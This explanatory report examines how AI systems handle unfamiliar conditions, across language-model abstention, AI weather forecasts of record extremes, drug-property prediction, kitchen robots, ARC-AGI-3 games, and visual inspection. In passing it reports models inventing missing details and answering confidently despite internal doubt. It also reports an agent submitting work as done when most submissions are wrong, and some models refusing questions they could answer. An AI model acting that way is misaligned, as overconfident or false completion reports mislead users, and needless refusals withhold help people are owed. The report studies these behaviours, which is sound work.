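A language model also uses softmax, to assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. A high probability means the word is a likely continuation, not that the statement is true. In practice, users depend on the text itself, and the clearest warning it can contain is an abstention, a statement that the model doesn't have the answer or that the question lacks a necessary detail.

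Training often discourages models from admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus λ for a wrong answer, where the developer chooses λ. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. Answering is therefore better than saying "I don't know" only when p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% if λ is 1 and 90% if λ is 9.

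In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, mostly from 2024, on questions that have no definite answer. One question gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but omits her weight. Larger models abstained hardly any more often than smaller ones. Two models further trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. These two models often invented the missing details, and gave definite final answers even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models show signs of recognising an unanswerable question but then answer it anyway.

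Questions about events after a model's training data ended are a direct test of unfamiliar conditions. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, put questions from August to December 2025 to small open models whose data ended earlier. The original models declined 24.5% of them. Versions trained to reason by reinforcement learning declined 16.7%, and versions trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model declined 8.2%. A further group, trained to imitate written-out reasoning, declined 77.4%, which looks like a success until one sees that they also declined 73.6% of questions from 2023, which their training data did cover. A refusal from those models says almost nothing about whether the question is new. (Some of the refusals may still have been for the best, since the original models got only about 6% of the 2023 questions exactly right.)

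The newest models do much better on hard factual questions, mostly because they have the answer more often. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 specialist questions, without search tools and with instructions to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so abstaining does not lower it. The best net score in November 2025 was 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, so more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

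On a harder version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% right and a net score of 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, or roughly one in eight of those it attempted. On over half of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A model that gets more questions right doesn't necessarily abstain more on the rest. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Fable 5 but gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the rest, up from 63.6%.

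Developers can train models to abstain far more. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on only 4% of the questions they did not get right. This rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

### Fluent text hides the usual signs of error

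People judge one another's knowledge partly from how they speak and write. Someone who doesn't know a subject tends to hesitate, use terms wrongly or stay vague. A language model learns to produce likely text, and writing that sounds expert can be likely even when a fact in it is wrong. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and one wrong answer is 28.0 million. Both have the right units and the requested decimal place, so a reader who doesn't already know the figure can't tell which is right.

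A confidence score doesn't necessarily replace the lost cues. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* saw a confidence score and an explanation beside each AI answer. When the people and the AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to decide who was right worked little better than chance. In one case, an AI agent wrongly answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may be better calibrated.

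Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon their own wrong answers 12% more often. But the teams' trust rose with surface similarity and the presence of quotations, even though coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right. Fluent text easily includes the first two, while checking the others takes effort that people make less often once they trust a system.

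### What a warning is worth

A warning lets the system abstain, or pass the case to a fallback, as a robotaxi does when it asks a remote worker for help. How useful this is depends on the number of false alarms, which in turn depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar cases and, by mistake, 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 cases:

| | 1% of cases are unfamiliar | 20% of cases are unfamiliar |
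| --- | --- | --- |
| True alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 15% | 82% |
| Unfamiliar cases missed | 10 | 200 |

In normal times, about five out of six alarms from a fairly good detector are false, so users have reason to start ignoring it. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more of the cases it should flag, and only a better signal can reduce both kinds of error.

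Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured such an improvement with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. They compared a filter based on the model's calibrated confidence with a separate component trained to judge its answers. On trivia questions, the filter let through answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The trained component let through answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. Per thousand questions, both methods gave about 45 wrong answers, but the trained component gave roughly 264 right ones and the filter 156. Even with the trained component, the system left more than two-thirds of the questions unanswered. On a second set of questions, scored with a rule that penalises mistakes, the trained component beat the filter but did worse than never answering at all.

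The rate of alarms can be more informative than any single alarm. In the table, the detector flags about 6% of all cases when 1% are unfamiliar and 22% when 20% are. An operator who sees the rate jump can tell that conditions have changed, even without knowing which alarms are true. This helps when unfamiliar cases keep arriving, as with a new camera or a new group of patients. It helps little on a single record-breaking day, because the operator can't tell that day's true alarm from the earlier false ones.

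## Measured errors in weather forecasting, chemistry and robotics

The best measurements of how AI systems perform in unfamiliar conditions come from weather forecasting, because researchers can check every forecast within days and compare it with the physics-based models that weather services still run. Chemistry and robotics have fewer measurements, but their errors take different forms.

### Record heat, cold and wind

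Zhang and colleagues divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into about 244,000 grid squares. A square set a record when its temperature or wind speed was more extreme than any there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. These values came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares and break them again the next day.

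The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai, plus operational versions of the first two. The physics-based HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind, even though all three AI models had smaller wind errors over 2020 as a whole. Its advantage on records was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

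The AI models also erred towards ordinary weather on cold records, forecasting temperatures that were too warm, and the errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. The AI models predicted fewer records than occurred. HRES's errors on cold records barely changed with the margin, and its forecasts for heat and wind records were only slightly too low.

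HRES has an advantage here because it calculates each forecast from equations for how air moves and exchanges heat. The same equations apply at 35 and 45 degrees, so the model can forecast a temperature that has never occurred. In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release about the study, Zhang advises against relying solely on AI for high-risk uses, and the team recommends running both kinds of model in parallel.

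A second AI model may be a poor substitute for the physics-based model as a check on the first. Zhang and colleagues compared which records each AI model predicted, found positive correlations between all of them, and concluded that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. The correlations are weak evidence for this, since two accurate models would also agree with each other. If two models each miss 40% of records, both will miss only 16% if their errors are independent, but 40% if they miss the same records, in which case comparing them won't reveal any of the misses.

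### The problem with grading only extreme days

If a newspaper graded forecasters only on days that set heat records, a forecaster who predicted record heat every day would get the best score, even though the forecasts would be useless. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, and it applies to any score calculated only on observed extremes.

Zhang and colleagues guarded against it in three ways. They reported errors over all days, which showed that no model was exaggerating extremes overall. They also measured precision (the share of predicted records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records that a model predicted). HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. Finally, they compared HRES with the operational GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES again did better.

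These checks don't settle what the growing errors mean. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that errors can grow with the margin of the record even when a forecast is ideal. The AI models in the study learned by minimising squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on a certain kind of day the temperature follows a bell curve with an average of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The ideal average forecast is always 38. If the old record is 40, the forecast looks worse the more extreme the days one selects:

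| Days selected | Their average temperature | Forecast | Average shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 40 degrees | 41.1 | 38 | 3.1 |
| Above 42 degrees | 42.7 | 38 | 4.7 |
| Above 44 degrees | 44.6 | 38 | 6.6 |

The shortfall more than doubles, although the forecaster has made no mistake. Growing errors are therefore weak evidence of a cap.

However, selection alone doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES's forecast were a random draw from the same bell curve, it would also average 38 degrees on the selected days, and its individual errors would be larger. The scoring may explain its advantage. Following standard practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the main AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the European Centre's own estimate of the weather at each hour. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, scoring every model against the same estimate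 each time. Two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were scored against the European Centre's estimate. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors in both cases. The wind finding is therefore more reliable than the temperature finding, which depends on which estimate is closer to the actual weather.

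### Newer models that forecast a range of outcomes

Each AI model in Zhang and colleagues' study gives a single forecast. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved, described these models to Carbon Brief as an "older generation". Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because they learn from the same historical data. The team has begun testing ensembles, according to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026). Two other groups published results in October 2026, and neither found that AI ensembles generally do worse than the physics-based ensemble on temperature records.

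In a study by Wessel and colleagues, AI ensembles forecast record heat in 2022 better than the European Centre's ensemble. For example, in the physics-based forecasts for London on 19 July made 36 and 12 hours ahead, every ensemble member was too cool, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual one.

Weather services, though, usually correct a raw ensemble statistically before using it. Wessel and colleagues applied a simple correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and the share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble fell from 39–45% to 9–16%, about as low as for the better AI system, WeatherNext 2. This was partly because the correction overstated the chance of records, putting it at about 1.4 times their actual frequency. On a score that also penalises false alarms, the correction improved on the raw ensemble by 14%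 for forecasts three days ahead, compared with 24% for WeatherNext 2. The AI advantage is therefore smaller than the comparison with the raw ensemble suggests.

Readings from 5,778 weather stations provide a check that doesn't depend on either estimate of the weather. The AI ensembles also did better on this check, but 50–52% of station records were hotter than all of their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Someone who needs to know the peak temperature at a particular place would still get forecasts that were too low about half the time.

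Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, and compared their performance as records were broken by larger margins. In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one at the level of the old heat record, and 55–62% better for heat at least two standard deviations beyond it. A standard deviation here measures how much the month's highest temperature varies from year to year. A soft cap would have made the AI ensembles' advantage shrink as the margin grew.

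The comparison for heat furthest beyond the record favours AI less than it appears to. It rests on only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble lost mainly because it gave such heat about eight times the probability warranted by how often it occurred. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse than the physics-based ones. Part of the false-alarm problem may come from the test, which took its record levels from ERA5. Most of the AI models were trained on and started from ERA5, while the physics-based ensemble runs on a slightly different version of the climate.

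Results for wind were mixed. In two-day forecasts, a small model called GenCast-mini scored 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble at the level of the old record. In ten-day forecasts, two of the other three AI ensembles lost their advantage on the strongest winds. Neither study covers rainfall, and each is based on a single year. AI ensembles are now better than the raw physics-based ensemble at predicting whether record heat is coming, but there is little evidence about the few records broken by the widest margins.

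AI forecasts of tropical cyclones have also improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, a 2026 evaluation of three AI ensembles, reports that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the paths of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did. Global models have had more trouble predicting intensity than paths. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system trained on both general weather data and a dedicated cyclone database. It predicted intensity better than specialised regional models did, and its path forecasts were as good as those the best global models make a day closer to the event. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) cites gains from some hybrid systems, which feed physics-based forecasts into a learned model, for heavy rain in Italy and extreme heat in the Yangtze basin.

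### Removing strong storms from the training data

An AI model that forecasts a local record well may have seen something similar elsewhere, so a good forecast doesn't show that it can extrapolate. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation by deleting strong storms from the training data and then having the model forecast even stronger ones.

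The researchers used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes little computing power to train, and measured each cyclone's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals in the tropics from the 1979 to 2015 weather data. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made another training set by removing a random quarter of the samples while keeping the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of the model on each version of the data, then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

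The models trained with strong cyclones, including those trained on the randomly reduced data, forecast the new ones fairly well. The model trained without them followed each storm's growth for about a day, until the storm neared the 988 limit. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980. When a forecast began from a storm already past the limit, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign of an error. Routine performance checks would not have revealed the problem either, because the model's scores for global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones were about as good as those of the other versions.

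The models applied some of what they learned in one ocean region to another. When strong cyclones were removed from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still forecast that many storms there would become very intense. For three of 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Deep storms outside the tropics did not help, although the reduced data still contained many with pressures below 988 hPa. A different mechanism drives these storms, and their winds and pressure are related differently.

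Adding physical laws to such a model may not fix the problem. Near the centre of a real cyclone, the wind and the pressure obey a simple balance of forces. FourCastNet's forecasts broke that balance whether or not the training data included strong cyclones, but only the models trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast intensity, because they lacked examples. It is unknown whether newer models need such examples as much, because few groups can afford to retrain them from scratch on altered data.

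The best-known successful AI forecast of an unprecedented event is for the Dubai storm of April 2024. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that rainfall averaged over the area around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 in the training data for that area. Five days ahead, GraphCast and the European Centre's AI model, AIFS, both forecast more than 50. FuXi forecast less than 33 five days ahead and reached 44 only one day ahead. The European Centre's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

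Dubai had not had such a storm before, but GraphCast's training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more. To test whether GraphCast had learned from those, the researchers trained it further on altered data in which rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai area never exceeded 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 millimetres, though it still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure. The researchers concluded that the original forecast came from "translocation", meaning learning from strong events in other regions. They found no evidence that GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker local events.

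This experiment is harder to interpret than deleting the storms, because the altered data gave strong storms the wrong rainfall, which would teach even a model capable of extrapolation that 30 millimetres was the limit. Separately, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres for five of the heaviest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, each of which brought at least 90, although its training data included a storm with 126. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to such models' tendency to smooth out small, intense features. Rare events can therefore be difficult to forecast even when the training data includes events as extreme.

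### Drug molecules unlike those in the training data

Before paying for laboratory tests, drug developers use machine learning to predict how the body will absorb and break down a compound and whether the compound will be toxic. The standard way to check such a model is to test it on molecules whose core ring structures are absent from the training data. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that passes this test also works on the most unusual molecules.

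They ranked groups of molecules by how much their chemical properties differed from those of the typical group and by how few similar groups there were, then used the top 20% as the test set. A control test used the same groups in the same proportions but assigned them in the standard way. Accuracy fell for all six properties. The table shows five of them. The first three are measured with the same kind of ranking score as in the chest X-ray study, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

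| Property | Standard test | Most unusual molecules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry into the brain (ranking score) | 0.879 | 0.409 |
| Absorption from the gut (ranking score) | 0.717 | 0.538 |
| Liver injury (ranking score) | 0.811 | 0.584 |
| Binding to blood proteins (average error, percentage points) | 11.2 | 17.9 |
| Solubility (average error, log units) | 1.37 | 1.92 |

The median rise in error across the six properties was 87%, with error on a ranking score measured as the score's distance from 1. For each property, this uses the average of the percentage rises in five runs. Averaging the errors across runs first gives a median of 61%, mostly because the gut-absorption model's results on the standard test varied widely between runs. The rise is large either way, but its exact size is uncertain.

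The model did worse than guessing at predicting which molecules enter the brain. From the least unusual fifth of the test molecules to the most unusual, the share that enter the brain fell from 65% to 14%, while the model's average predicted probability of entry rose from 71% to 91%. A chemist looking for compounds that enter the brain would have tended to choose the wrong ones by picking those with the highest scores.

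A more capable network, which reads each molecule's structure directly, did not reverse the ranking, but it scored only 0.659 on the unusual molecules, compared with 0.888 on the standard test. Four training methods meant to make models more robust made almost no difference. Zheng and colleagues argue that the main problem is a lack of relevant data, which training methods can't replace.

These results probably overstate the errors that a drug company would see, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult test molecules and the models were small. Large models first trained on many other molecules might do better. Four ways of measuring how unusual a molecule is often disagreed, with an average correlation of only 0.32, and this finding applies more widely than the error figures. A company that uses only one of these measures to flag unfamiliar molecules would miss many that the others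 would flag.

### Robots in unfamiliar kitchens

Robots face a different kind of unfamiliarity, because they can often find the missing information themselves. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) presents ten tasks in simulated kitchens that require a robot to find something out before it can finish. It may have to open cupboards to find an object, for example, or tip a mug to read the label underneath. The robot ends each attempt by pressing a button to submit its work, so it has to judge when it is done.

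One of the models tested was π0.5, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. The researchers trained it on 5,000 demonstrations of these tasks, totalling 366 hours. They then tested it in kitchens with different materials and textures, and with some new arrangements of the tasks. It succeeded once in 500 attempts. The unfamiliar scenes may not be the only cause of the failures, because π0.5 has no memory of what it did earlier in an attempt, and most of these tasks require such memory.

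General-purpose multimodal models, which handle both text and images, did better even though they had no training on the tasks. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 23.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 23.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 each succeeded in between 11% and 14%, and the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 2%.

Clumsiness was not the main reason for these low scores. When the researchers supplied the hidden information and tested single skills, such as picking up an object or turning a cube, three of the models succeeded 72–81% of the time. Liu and colleagues then traced each of those models' failures on the full tasks to the first mistake that it didn't repair:

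| First unrepaired mistake | Share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| Never obtained the necessary information | 38–41% |
| Had the information but decided wrongly | 25–34% |
| Failed to carry out the right action | 19–23% |
| Disturbed something else in the scene | 7–13% |

The robot's most common error was to stop looking too soon. When an object stayed hidden in an unopened drawer or box, that drawer or box had typically appeared in the camera images at least five times. Covering objects or moving them out of view lowered success by 8 to 10 percentage points, and missing information caused all the additional failures.

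The models also differed in how they handled a hidden mechanism. In one task, the robot had to release sliding bolts in the right order because they blocked one another. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both succeeded in 94% of attempts when the bolts were visible. When a cover hid the bolts, the models had to find the order by trial and error. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 96% of these attempts, but Opus 5.5 succeeded in 37%. In about half of its failures, Opus 5.5 pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan.

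When a model presses the submit button, users can't assume the job is finished. GPT-6 Astra pressed it in almost every attempt, but only 27% of its submissions were correct, compared with 44% of Gemini 4 Argon's.

### What a routine test would have missed

In all three fields, a system could pass a sensible test and still fail in conditions not far beyond it. The drop was most abrupt for the brain-entry model, which did worse than guessing on the most unusual molecules but scored 0.805 on the next most unusual 10%, which Zheng and colleagues had set aside for tuning. A developer who tested on gradually stranger molecules and stopped at the tuning set would have seen only a modest decline. FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones would have passed a test on weak ones, and the robot agents passed most tests of single skills.

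The form of an error affects what a user can do about it. AI models that produce a single forecast tend to predict milder weather than occurs when temperatures break records, so a forecaster who knows this can allow for it. Users of the brain-entry model could not make a similar correction, because its ranking had reversed and only laboratory results could reveal that. A robot can often avoid its error by opening one more drawer, if it detects that it hasn't looked everywhere.

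The fallbacks differ too. A weather service that keeps both systems running can compare an AI forecast with a physics-based one at little extra cost. Someone can open the cupboards a robot skipped, but that means doing some of the work the robot was meant to save. For an unusual molecule, the dependable check is a laboratory test, which the model was used to avoid.

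## How well current general-purpose models handle new problems

A weather model's way of forecasting does not change after its training ends. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can adapt during use without retraining. It tries something, reads the result and uses it to choose the next step. A model that does this well might handle conditions that its training data never covered. By late 2026, the best models were more efficient than most people on one demanding test of this ability, a set of video games without instructions. On some other tasks, they were still far behind people in the latest published results.

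### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 games for the test it introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas, such as the idea that objects persist and collide. They considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it without having seen it before. It published 25 games and kept 110 private, and it scores commercial models on 55 of the private ones.

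A model earns credit for each level it completes, depending on how many actions it needed:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level, and a cap limits the credit for beating it. If people took 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 50 gets 4%, at which point the testers stop the run. Later levels count for more because they combine skills learned in earlier ones. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

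When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A model would score about that much if it matched people on the first level of four of the 55 games and completed nothing else. A typical person also scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

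### Two setups and two sets of scores

Scores rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, but the two ends of that range come from different setups.

In the standard setup, the model's written reply carries over to the next turn, but its private reasoning does not. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move from a record of its past actions and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest moves. In the provider's setup, the model keeps its private reasoning, and the software summarises the record when it grows too long. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

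OpenAI has an obvious interest in the more flattering number. ARC Prize now publishes both numbers, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how they differ. The standard setup compares models through the same plain interface, while the provider's setup measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. The most recent figures below come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

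| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes results from the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out about its own coverage and that of others. On the standard setup alone, the score still rose eightfold from Sol to Astra.

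Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. The provider's setup was also cheaper than the standard one, but its best run still cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 a game for a human tester before bonuses.

Software written for particular games can raise scores too, but the benefit may not carry over to other games. With a program that researchers had developed on three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. By contrast, OpenAI uses the features in its setup in its ordinary products and did not design them around these games. Strands Agents, which makes general software for running AI agents, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus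 5 in its own run, compared with an official score of 30.16%.

A model's best score is therefore a poor guide to how well a product built on that model will perform. If a company put GPT-6 Astra in a customer-service tool that discards the model's reasoning after every message, the tool would adapt to unfamiliar requests much less well than expected from the model's published score.

### How earlier models lost

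For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared each model's written reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but failed to use that information. One game requires the player to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had noted that one key turned the bucket and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%.

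The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The models described other games as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, then wasted actions testing those games' rules.

A game labelled ka59, which has two characters and two target outlines, shows how winning a level can mislead a model. Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, although its reasoning wrongly described a click as teleporting the active character. The level was easy enough to finish despite this error. The second level depended on matching shapes and pushing them, which the teleporting theory did not cover. Opus 4.7 extended the theory into a rule that clicking each target would fill it, never recovered, and scored 2% on the game. GPT-5.5, by contrast, correctly described the outlines and the second character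 but never committed to a plan based on them.

More than one rule explained the win on the first level, and only a later level could distinguish between them, as with the two curves that agree up to x = 1.

The test setup may be partly responsible for these failures. A model that forgets its reasoning after every move would probably keep reopening settled questions, as GPT-5.5 did when it named a mirror effect in one game and then went on to consider four other genres. ARC Prize had to use a special mode to see GPT-5.5's reasoning, so those runs differ somewhat from the scored ones. Forgetting explains Opus 4.7's failure less well, because that model held on to one wrong idea for too long.

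### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

GPT-6 Astra kept notes on each game in a shorthand that it invented as it played. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces. Other entries list which mechanisms to extend or shorten, in what order, and where to click. Earlier models also kept notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise.

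In the provider's setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, because even a model that could solve the games might need far more exploration. Instead, once a model had correctly worked out the rules, it usually finished about as efficiently as a person.

In a separate run, ARC Prize let Astra write and execute code. For a maze with guards, it built a route-finder, added combat rules, then modelled the moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. A check like that could have exposed Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59 during the first level. Human testers had no code or scratch pad, so this run shows what the model can do with tools but is weak evidence of how it compares with people.

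### New mathematics

An open mathematical problem is new in a strong sense, because no training data can contain its solution. AI helped solve several famous ones in 2026. Faisal mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's model Claude. Another example is OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

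These results show that AI can do more than repeat what is in its training data. They also show that how hard a problem is for people doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for AI. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that every network that stays connected when any single link is removed has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can learn in minutes.

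Mathematics has an advantage over most unfamiliar conditions because proofs can be checked. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer verifies every step. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, a user who takes the same model's first answer gets a wrong one 99% of the time.

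Checking also helps during training, because developers can reward correct answers automatically, although the puzzle experiments described earlier showed that a strategy learned this way can fail when the task changes. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argued in April that reasoning models could automate a field, provided that the underlying model already covers the field's knowledge and the field gives exact feedback on what is correct. GPT-6 Astra's results weaken the case for the first condition, since the private games were built to share as little as possible with anything a model could have studied. The results don't affect the case for the second, because a game gives exact feedback every time a level ends.

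### Looking again at a picture

ARC-AGI-3 supplies the screen as text, so a model that plays it well may still be poor at examining images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with ActiveVision, a set of 85 questions about realistic but artificial images. The tasks include following a rope through a tangle, counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial view and spotting which of several shapes differ between two panels. Each image contains too much detail for a short description, so the viewer has to keep looking back at it.

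Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. GPT-5.5 reached its score at the highest reasoning effort, which cost nearly a hundred times as much as the lowest. At the lowest effort it got 2.4%, the same as it scored without the picture.

The models counted too few objects, and the shortfall grew with the number of objects. On three tasks that required them to list what a path passed, they usually made a mistake within the first two steps, and none ever completed a path. When comparing panels, they mostly answered that nothing had changed. A user who relied on such a model to inspect parts or compare scans would therefore miss many real defects or changes.

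Writing code helped, and Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the questions with it, taking about 14 minutes on each. But the code often failed on realistic textures, and the models then didn't notice the failure. In one picture, GPT-5.5 had to count the areas enclosed by a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones. For a connected network drawn without crossings, that number is the number of strands minus the number of beads, plus one. The true answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. GPT-5.5's colour filter found only 67 strands and 56 beads, so it applied the formula correctly but got 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. Looking at the marked-up picture would have revealed the missing beads.

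The ActiveVision results were published in July 2026 and cover models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between two successive OpenAI models, so the ActiveVision scores may be badly out of date. ActiveVision also has only five questions per task. However, there is more recent evidence of a related weakness. The most common error in the simulated kitchens, where GPT-6 Astra was one of the two best models, was stopping the search too soon.

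### Tasks without an exact check

Many real tasks in unfamiliar conditions are open-ended, meaning that nobody can say in advance exactly what counts as success. For example, when a hospital plans its response to an unknown disease, several plans may be defensible, but the hospital can carry out only one, and the consequences take weeks to appear.

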